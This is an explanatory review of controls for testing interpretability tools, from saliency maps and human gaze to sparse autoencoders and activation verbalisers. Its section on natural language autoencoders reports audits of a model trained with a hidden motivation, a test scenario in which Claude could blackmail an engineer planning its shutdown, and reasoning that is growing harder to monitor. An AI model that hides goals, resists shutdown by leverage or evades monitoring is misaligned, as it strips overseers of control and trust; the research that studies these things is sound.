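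That argument works only if the methods are already known to be equally faithful. Mohseni and colleagues say that they assume the explanations are faithful and do not try to measure faithfulness with their benchmark. A human standard is also least reliable when a model uses evidence that people would not, which is when a developer most needs a correct map.

Gaze is an imperfect record even of human decisions. Müller and colleagues point out that people can recognise the type of a scene at a glance, without moving their eyes. People also look where an object is likely to be and find it isn't there. These looks add to the gaze map although they contributed nothing to the answer.

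### How the form of the reference changes the result

Even when researchers agree on the object, they can represent it in several ways. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) turns each object's mask into four references: the filled region, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. It compares these with maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on artificial shapes, brain scans and chest scans.

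An edge filter could look nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on whether someone drew the reference as an outline or a filled shape. For example, a square 20 pixels wide contains 400 pixels, and its one-pixel outline contains 76. If a map marks only the outline, its overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) is 76/400, or 0.19, with the filled square and 1 with the outline. A map that fills the whole square scores 1 against the filled square and 0.19 against the outline.

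Karagoz and colleagues also compared measures that use every score in a map with measures that first reduce the map to "highlighted" and "not highlighted". They measured how well the resulting rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for reversed order. τ was 0.67 for flat artificial shapes and 0.42 for both three-dimensional shapes and brain scans. For chest scans it was −0.17, and the best-matching reference changed for three of the four methods. They accept agreement with a reference as a practical proxy for agreement with expert annotations, but warn that a high score does not establish faithfulness.

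### Deletion and insertion tests

The usual alternative is to edit the image and observe how the network responds, as in the deletion test. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) pairs this test with an insertion test, which starts from an uninformative image, such as a blurred or black one, and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. The area under the probability curve should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

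Suppose we delete a photograph one quarter at a time. If we follow one map's order, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.26. If we follow another map's order, it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.52. The first map does better because it ranks the important quarter higher.

An object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds, needs a different score because its boxes can move. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies the overlap between the old and new boxes by the new confidence and divides by the old confidence. If the detector's confidence in a car falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the boxes overlap by 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25.

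Both tests have to fill in the missing pixels with something, and the choice can affect the result. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends that tests of vision transformers block attention to the missing patches instead of filling them in, but notes that researchers in medical imaging still rarely do this.

Researchers often draw strong conclusions from these tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* reports an insertion score of 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order. It takes this and the deletion result as confirmation that the maps show the network's evidence rather than "a plausible-looking overlay". A gaze map is such an overlay by construction, because it records where people look, so running the same tests on one is a good way to check that inference.

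### Gaze maps that beat attribution methods

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran this check on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, using 144 ImageNet photographs. They used gaze maps from people who named the object as quickly as possible and from people who explained its label. Both kinds of gaze map were less faithful than maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on both tests. Gaze maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task, perhaps because people look at more of the relevant features when explaining.

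The researchers then tested two object detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on driving scenes. Forty-nine people searched one set of 160 scenes for vehicles, and 27 people searched another. The detectors' saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and two new variants, FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the grid, which loses information about where each car is. The new variants instead multiply the gradient and activation cell by cell.

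The deletion test filled removed areas with random colours, and the insertion test added areas to a black image. Liu and colleagues measured deletion by the drop in the detector's score, so a higher result was better on both tests. This time the gaze maps scored higher than the attribution methods on insertion in most cases. They also scored higher on deletion for YOLOv5s, but the two FullGrad variants appeared to do better on deletion for Faster R-CNN. The researchers discount that exception because the FullGrad maps were fragmented, which can distort the deletion score.

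One interpretation is that the attribution methods were poor. On YOLOv5s, the four methods had insertion scores between 0.004 and 0.025, so adding the pixels they ranked highest hardly improved detection, and beating them is a modest achievement. Liu and colleagues accept this interpretation but also suggest that people and detectors use similar information to find vehicles.

The evidence for the shared strategy is thin. If that strategy explained the result, we might expect attribution maps that resembled gaze more closely to be more faithful. But for the FullGrad variants, similarity to gaze correlated with the insertion score at only 0.18 on YOLOv5s and 0.09 on Faster R-CNN, and it had no significant correlation with the deletion score on either detector.

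The tests may also give a high score to any map that covers the vehicles. The people were searching for vehicles, and the detectors' output was mostly boxes around vehicles. Liu and colleagues stopped each test once the edited area equalled the total area of the boxes. By then, a map that fills the vehicles evenly would remove or restore nearly all of them, even if it showed nothing about which parts of a vehicle the detector used. A map of scattered specks would leave most of each vehicle unchanged. The comparison lacked the obvious control, a map that fills the boxes.

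A second experiment in the paper provides some support for this explanation. Liu and colleagues built a method called HAG-XAI, which has eight adjustable numbers that control how it combines and blurs a detector's gradients and activations. They tuned these numbers to make the maps match human gaze, then switched off parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Higher is better in every column:

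| Detector and version | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, no added components | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
| YOLOv5s, blurring only | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv5s, full method | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.691 |
| Faster R-CNN, no added components | 0.776 | 0.056 | 0.535 |
| Faster R-CNN, blurring only | 0.669 | 0.132 | 0.640 |
| Faster R-CNN, full method | 0.670 | 0.129 | 0.720 |

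On YOLOv5s, blurring alone produced more than 90% of the improvement in every column. On Faster R-CNN, it more than doubled the insertion score but lowered the deletion score. The researchers used gaze to choose the amount of blur, but blurring can't show which features a detector relies on. It mainly turns specks into solid patches, which helps on a test that rewards coverage.

Tuning the classifiers' maps to gaze made them more human-like but slightly less faithful in most cases. Telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart may depend on details that people don't need to look at, so covering the object would help less. A shared strategy for detecting vehicles is still possible, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of coverage.

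### Human maps and a vision-language model

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, found a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images in free text. Shen compared several attribution methods with human attention maps from the dataset VQA-HAT. These are results from editing the top 30% of image patches:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
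| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE, Shen's method | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |

The human maps probably had an advantage on Shen's insertion test, which restores patches to a blurred picture, because they were made in much the same way. People sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. That similarity doesn't explain the maps' better deletion scores, which suggest that the model needed much of the same visual evidence as people.

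Shen calls the human maps a "pseudo-ground-truth" but also warns that agreement with them does not guarantee faithfulness. In one example, the model correctly identified the type of tennis court in an image. People looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay surface and the lines. The human map would be a poor standard for judging an explanation of that answer.

The model's apparent similarity to people also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same model and questions, the rank correlation with human attention ranged from −0.15 to 0.25.

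### Fragments chosen by people and by attribution methods

The last way to compare human and attribution maps is to show only the region each one selects. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, using the 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes from the earlier Dresden study. They kept the most important 5% of each photograph and blacked out the rest. People had chosen some of these fragments, by deliberate gaze or by drawing. The others came from applying Grad-CAM or XRAI to a ResNet-152 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients scores within segments of the image.

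In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a label and then a fragment, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from a similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the ResNet-152 and checked whether the correct class was among its five most likely answers.

| Fragments chosen by | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor scenes | People's errors: landscapes | Network correct: objects | Network correct: landscapes |
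|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% |

The network recognised object fragments selected by drawing far more often than those selected using its own attribution maps. It recognised none of the indoor fragments, however they were selected. Each of the network's percentages comes from only 20 photographs, so gaze and Grad-CAM differ by a single photograph on objects. Drawing and Grad-CAM differ by ten, which is harder to dismiss.

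People did about equally well with drawn fragments and gaze fragments, which had largely similar contents, but the network did much worse with the gaze fragments. Müller and colleagues suspect the fragments' shape caused this, since the gaze fragments were often scattered blobs and the drawn ones were more connected. If so, the network's accuracy partly measures how well it handles an unusual black mask.

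The advantage of the drawings also disappeared as the fragments grew. For indoor scenes, XRAI's fragments were the easiest for the network to recognise once they covered about 25% of the picture. For landscapes, fragments from both attribution methods became easier to recognise than the drawn ones at 35% to 40%. For objects, however, drawn and XRAI fragments became harder for the network to recognise as they grew.

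Earlier studies using image fragments gave conflicting results on whether human or attribution maps select more useful regions. Müller and colleagues describe one in which people recognised a scene from fewer segments when a network had chosen them than when other people had. The people choosing segments had concentrated on the main object and left out the context. In another, a network trained to tell similar birds apart needed a smaller area of the image when human gaze had selected it, because people had looked at the distinguishing feature. Which maps are more useful seems to depend on whether the task requires context or one small detail.

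Fragments test whether a region is enough for recognition, not whether the network used it in the full photograph. Grad-CAM's fragments of lighthouses often showed the base and some surroundings instead of the more distinctive top. People found these hard to recognise, but the network may still have relied on the base and the coastline when given the full photograph. A more direct test would be to delete those areas from the full photograph and compare the effect with that of deleting the top.

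## The same controls applied to language-model tools

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attribution map can score each word in a sentence. Researchers have compared these scores with how long people look at each word, much as they compare heatmaps with where people look in pictures. Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words. Both kinds of explanation can restate the input, and some of the controls that detect this resemble the ones for images.

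### Eye movements in reading

Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, compared the fixations of people reading English with gradient-based scores and attention weights from language models. The gradient-based scores correlated strongly with the fixations, but the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, did not. Hollenstein and Beinborn suggested that gradient-based scores might be the more cognitively plausible way to interpret these models.

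*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) compared models' attention weights with the recorded gaze of people reading for a particular task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Training a model further on the same task did not make its attention weights more like the readers' gaze. If attention matched gaze because models and readers do the task in similar ways, we would expect this training to improve the match.

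Gaze in reading has a simpler explanation. People tend to skip short, common words and spend longer on long, rare ones, whatever they are reading for. Suppose a sentiment classifier relies entirely on the word "dull" in this sentence, and a reader spends the following (invented) times on each word:

```
word              letters   reading time (ms)   faithful map
The                  3             60                 0
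cinematographer     15            520                 0
made                 4            210                 0
a                    1             30                 0
dull                 4            240                 1
film                 4            230                 0
```

Word length in letters correlates with reading time at 0.94, while the faithful map correlates at only 0.07. Word length is therefore a strong model-independent control for text, as the central blob is for pictures. A correlation with gaze is interesting only if some of it remains after accounting for word length and frequency.

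*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking* (2022) also uses annotations. These are probably a better reference than gaze for a classifier of style or sentiment, because an annotator can mark "dull" and ignore "cinematographer". But annotations still record what matters to people, and the classifier may use something else.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep the sum close to the original activations while using only a few directions at a time. Researchers hope each direction, which they call a feature, stands for one concept the model uses, such as legal terminology.

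Nobody can review that many features by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe them. They give it passages that strongly activate a feature, and it writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the accuracy of the predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a version of the randomisation test to these scores. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained new autoencoders for each of these versions:

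- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it occurred

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with some words marked, and judged from the description whether the feature was active on those words. On the largest Pythia model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the smallest, the randomised versions scored relatively low. An earlier study of one-layer models had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained models from random ones.

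The control helps explain the high scores. In the randomised versions, each word always starts from the same vector, and some trace of that vector survives the random layers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word. It can't do this in the control because the word has no consistent vector.

One feature of a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. A text search for that word would have found the same passages. The feature's automatic description, which was about people or entities with authority over something, makes a string of letters sound like a concept.

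Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. This entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

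The descriptions can still be true despite these results. A random network can have a direction for "Stark", and an autoencoder that finds it has described the network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this. They show that the average score can be high whether or not the features reflect anything the model learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

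According to a commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them.

Other measures do separate trained from random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high description scores for both a trained and a random GPT-2, but the random model's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, three trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and random versions of them scored 0.60 to 0.68. The study attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings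 that pass through the random layers.

### Random dictionaries on trained models

Using a language model with random weights tests whether a score depends on what the language model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether it depends on what the autoencoder has learned, by leaving the language models intact and restricting parts of the autoencoder to random values.

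An autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is how active it is. The decoder holds the directions and the encoder calculates the activity. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions. Another froze the encoder's weights, so that chance determined which passages activated each feature most. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

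The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for predicting a concept such as sentiment from the features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, a good edit changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language people speak there.

Most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts at right angles to some useful direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02.

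The fully frozen versions usually did worse. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. On editing, the trained version scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and the frozen ones scored about 0.6. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

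The exception was predicting a concept from a single feature, where the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance. This test therefore provides little evidence about whether the dictionary is meaningful. The other tests distinguish trained from frozen autoencoders, but a score of 0.6 would look respectable without the baseline.

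Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, which gives more direct evidence of a problem because they knew the correct features. They generated activations from 3,200 directions, some of which were active much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

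Random dictionaries are also a useful baseline for reproducibility. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* trained autoencoders with limited computing power and compared their dictionaries. Reconstruction could appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between the dictionaries was within 1.5% of that expected from random ones.

### The text-only control

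Some tools turn the activations of the model under study, the target, directly into text. They pass the activations to a second language model, the **verbaliser**, which answers a question about them. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into a verbaliser, which needs no extra training if it is a copy of the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer such questions and gives it the activations of all the tokens.

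Verbalisers need a different kind of control from vision tools. Edge filters and gaze maps resemble attribution maps because all three follow things that stand out to a viewer. With a verbaliser, the readable content of the input leaks into the answer, whether or not any word stands out. If the activations reveal that the text mentions the United States, the verbaliser can answer a question about the country's currency from its own knowledge. Word length would not work as a control, because the control must be able to read the text and answer the question.

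Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, built such a control. By privileged information they mean information that someone could get from the model's internal state but not by prompting the model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the target model on an input that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and record its activations.
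2. Give the verbaliser the activations and a question, such as what the country's currency is, but not the input text. Record how often it answers correctly.
3. Give an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. Record how often it answers correctly.
4. Compare the two. If the text alone gives an equally good score, the test can't show that the verbaliser conveyed anything more than the text.

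Li and colleagues used six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of these tools, including the sports that athletes play and the countries that foods come from. The average scores were:

| Target and verbaliser | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the text-only control on two of the six kinds of question with Llama, by 0.07 and 0.08. But an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbaliser trained to answer briefly.

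LIT never saw the text, so it could have learned which country the question was about only from the activations. The tie leaves open whether it also got the answer from them. To see how far the input alone could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. With activations from every token, this method also averaged 0.64.

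### Changing what the target model knows

The text-only control can expose a weak test, but it can't show whose knowledge produced an answer when the target and the verbaliser know the same things. Li and colleagues therefore taught the target facts about fictional people that the verbaliser had not learned. In one version, a person's attributes fitted what their name suggests. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so that someone with an Italian-sounding name might come from Korea. In the third, both the people and the attributes were pure fantasy. These are the scores for naming a person's country with Llama:

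| Facts taught to the target | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score of 0.72 is twice the text-only score, but the second row shows that it depended on the name being a good clue. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was describing what the names suggested rather than what the target had learned.

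Li and colleagues also reversed the roles by training the verbaliser on fantasy facts that the target had never been trained on. LIT's answers matched these facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of the matches may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But even those came from the verbaliser, because the target had no information about the facts.

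The verbaliser may not have caused all the failures. In another experiment, the researchers trained a simple classifier directly on the target's activations, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The target could have learned a fact without representing it clearly in the recorded activations. The researchers also used only models of about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

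### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a newer kind of verbaliser in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains two copies of the target model together, one to turn an activation into a text explanation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

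This goal can also reward restating the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model, so if the explanation contained the exact input text, the copy could in principle recompute the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. They found that explanations became more informative during training, for example about a user's gender or occupation. But those traits can be inferred from the context, so a text-only control might identify them too.

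The audit results are better evidence because they concern something that the input doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the new tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. If the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, it may have had the same motivation. Its answers would still help an auditor, but they could have come from its own weights instead of the activations.

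The tool's reports that Claude suspected it was being tested are harder to interpret. In one simulation, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude did not write that it suspected a test, but the tool's explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The scenario might seem constructed to anyone who read it, so the verbaliser could have produced this explanation even if Claude had no such suspicion. A text-only control would give the transcript to an ordinary copy of Claude and ask whether it looked like a test.

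Anthropic found signs that the model suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Benchmark problems and real conversations are different texts, so this comparison doesn't show whether the tool is responding to the model's suspicion or to the text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports a more useful check. Researchers steered the model's awareness of being tested, and the tool's readings shifted as predicted. Steering changes the activations directly, so when the text is unchanged, it can't explain the shift. This shows that the tool can detect suspicion when researchers put it there, but not that every reading on an ordinary transcript is correct.

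The explanations also contain errors. One included a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the transcript, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings with other methods.

### How developers now rate these tools

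In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards work that directly solves safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders for this purpose. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

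A model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers therefore need tools that read activations more than before, but the written reasoning they might use to check those tools is becoming less informative.

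*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

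## What agreement with a model-independent map does and does not show

Most of the experiments on images and text compare explanations with a control, but they test different things. This table compares the main cases.

| Study | Control | Question | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Random-weight networks, edge detector | Does the map change when the weights do? | Network | Gradient maps changed. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed with the late layers; a bug affected the early ones |
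| Yona and Greenfeld | Random-weight networks | The same, on purpose-built tasks | Network and task | Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps both changed |
| Hooker and colleagues | Sobel filter, random order | Are the top pixels informative about the label? | Image, then a retrained network | Basic methods mostly did no better than the filter; two averaged variants did far better |
| Casper and colleagues | Edge detector | Does the map mark a planted patch? | Neither in a controlled way | Only occlusion consistently beat the detector |
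| Clark and colleagues | Laplace filter, the photograph | Does a watermark get more importance if it was informative in training? | Image and network | Slightly more; its mere presence mattered much more |
| Yang and Kim | A network trained on other labels | Does an object get more importance if the network needs it? | Image and network | Grad-CAM tracked the need; Guided Backpropagation hardly did |
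| Kuturin and colleagues | Edge map, central blob, random scores | Does deleting the marked region change the output? | Image, on two detectors | Many methods beat random scores on one detector, none on the other |
| Stefani and colleagues | None | Does the map match gaze? | Network and method together | Correlations up to 0.74 |
| Langlois and colleagues | Two older salience programs | Does the map match human responses? | Network and method | Attribution maps did about as well as the programs |
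| Liu and colleagues | Gaze maps as rival explanations | Does editing the marked region change the output? | Image | Gaze maps lost on classifiers and won in most cases on vehicle detectors |
| Heap and colleagues | Random-weight language models | Do feature descriptions score lower without training? | Network | Scores overlapped on the largest model |
| Li and colleagues | The input text alone | Do activations add anything to the text? | The explainer's input, and what the model knew | The text alone did as well or better on average |

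### Agreements and conflicts, method by method

Guided Backpropagation has the most contradictory results. In Yang and Kim's experiments, its maps showed the edges of a pasted dog no matter how little the network relied on the dog. Yet its maps left out the baboon in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs. Both results fit the earlier explanation that the maps mostly reflect the convolutional layers, which fine-tuning can change, and hardly depend on the layers that choose the class.

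How well Integrated Gradients does depends on the test. On locally edited photographs, Kuturin and colleagues found that deleting the regions it ranked highest changed the detector's output more than deleting random regions did. But its maps located the edits barely better than random scores did. Average precision, which measures how well a map ranks edited pixels above the others, was 0.180 for Integrated Gradients and 0.170 for random scores. It was 0.462 for the central blob, which had failed the deletion test. One of the researchers' own methods passed the deletion test on both edited and fully generated photographs, although it located the edits less precisely than random scores did.

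The edge map even won one of the localisation tests, with its brightest point inside the edited region in 65% of the photographs. Occlusion, the best of the attribution methods that produced a usable map for every photograph, scored 60.5%. Signs that a photograph is artificial can be spread over the whole frame, so a faithful map need not mark the edited region. Occlusion's lower score therefore doesn't show that it explained the detector worse.

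In Yang and Kim's experiments, Grad-CAM tracked how useful the dog was better than the other attribution maps did, but none of its variants showed an advantage in Kuturin and colleagues' deletion test. The networks may explain the difference, since Yang and Kim used a convolutional network and compact objects, while Kuturin and colleagues used a transformer and diffuse evidence. Occlusion has the most consistent record, though a deletion test favours it because both cover regions of the image.

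### The argument from resemblance

A sceptic could argue against attribution maps as follows:

1. The attribution map closely resembles a map made without the network.
2. Therefore, it contains little information about the network.
3. Therefore, nobody can use it to check the network.

The opening claim is often true, but researchers need to establish it for each method and kind of image. Neither inference holds in general.

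### How much of the resemblance comes from position

Two maps can resemble each other because both have higher values near the middle of the picture. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after accounting for this shared centre bias.

Suppose an attribution map A correlates with a gaze map G at 0.70, and each correlates with a central blob C at 0.80. These numbers are invented. If the blob were all that the two maps had in common, we would expect them to correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so most of the 0.70 needs no further explanation. The partial correlation is

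r(A,G | C) = (r_AG − r_AC · r_GC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_GC²)] = (0.70 − 0.64) / (0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.17

To get the same number directly, we would fit the blob to each map, subtract it, and correlate what was left.

The result is sensitive to the choice of blob. With a slightly different blob, the partial correlation would be 0.31 if the blob correlated with both maps at 0.75, and −0.02 if it correlated with both at 0.84. Researchers should therefore choose the blob's width before they see the results, or report several widths. If a network relies on an object in the middle of the frame, subtracting the blob also removes some of the agreement that the object produced. So a low partial correlation means that the comparison can't separate the object from its position, and the map may still depend on the network.

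Stefani and colleagues did not make this correction for their bird photographs, where the correlation between Grad-CAM and gaze was 0.74. They argue that their comparison measures an emergent property of the network because gaze played no part in training. Training without gaze does rule out the possibility that the network learned to imitate it, but a central blob can also match gaze well without being trained on it.

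### Whether the control is really independent

Some gaze maps come from programs that predict gaze, and the best of these programs are not fully independent of image classifiers. In *DeepGaze II*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016) kept the features of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, unchanged and trained only a few further layers to predict where people look. The resulting model captured about 87% of what a model could explain about people's fixations. Its predecessor, *Deep Gaze I* (2014), which also reused an object-recognition network, captured 56%.

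Researchers also test attribution methods on VGG-19. If an attribution map for a VGG-19 classifier matches a DeepGaze II map, the shared features could be the reason. DeepGaze II is still a useful control in that its map stays the same when someone retrains the classifier. But to show that a person could have made the attribution map without a trained vision network, researchers need a match with a control that doesn't use one, such as recorded gaze, an edge filter or a central blob.

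DeepGaze II also gives a reason to expect a faithful attribution map to agree partly with human gaze. If features learned for recognising objects predict gaze this well, a classifier that uses them may well depend on many of the places where people look.

### From resemblance to lack of information

If the network is fixed and the attribution method adds no random noise, the attribution map depends only on the image. A good enough program could then learn to predict the map from the image without running the network. This would be true even of a perfect explanation, so being predictable from the image is not a flaw in a map. To find out whether the map depends on the network, researchers have to keep the image the same and change the network.

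An edge filter produces the same map whichever network is in use, so comparing two networks on one image cancels whatever the maps share with the filter. In this invented example, network A relies on a watermark and network B doesn't. Each column gives the share of a map's total score that falls on each region:

```
region        edge filter   network A   network B   A minus B

bird's head      0.40          0.38        0.42       -0.04
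watermark        0.30          0.34        0.28       +0.06
branch           0.20          0.19        0.20       -0.01
sky              0.10          0.09        0.10       -0.01
```

The maps for networks A and B correlate with the edge filter at 0.98 and 0.99, and both look like edge maps. But they differ most on the watermark, which is the difference the developer needs to know about. This difference is useful only if it is larger than the variation between networks trained in the same way from different random starts. In Clark and colleagues' watermark study, the corresponding difference was real on average but too small to identify a single network reliably.

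In Sirotkina's gaze data for news photographs, the central blob scored almost as well as a map of other viewers' gaze, even though it contains no information about the individual picture. Everything that the picture adds is in the small difference between those two scores. Sirotkina found that deep gaze predictors recovered at least seven tenths of that difference once she had corrected for centre bias.

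A faithful map can also resemble a gaze map because the network relies on what people look at. When Yang and Kim removed the pasted objects from their pictures, the accuracy of the network trained to name those objects fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, roughly chance. A faithful map of that network has to mark the object, and a gaze map probably would too, so this resemblance is no reason to mark down the attribution map.

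Randomisation tests are better evidence than resemblance because they change the network, but some guidance infers too much from them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, failing such a test implies that the heatmap doesn't depend on what the model has learned. This doesn't hold in general, because a method that had failed on ordinary photographs passed on the espresso and baboon pictures. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues more defensibly that a failure shows that, for that combination of method and task, the network's built-in structure is strong enough to produce something that looks like an explanation.

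### From little information to no use

A map that contains little information about a network may still be enough for a particular check. Adebayo and colleagues say that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave its output the same. They recommend rejecting a method when one of its invariances conflicts with the task. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely change when the late layers do, so the method is unsuitable for explaining why a network answered "cat" instead of "dog", but it may still be suitable for checking whether fine-tuning has taught the early layers to ignore baboons.

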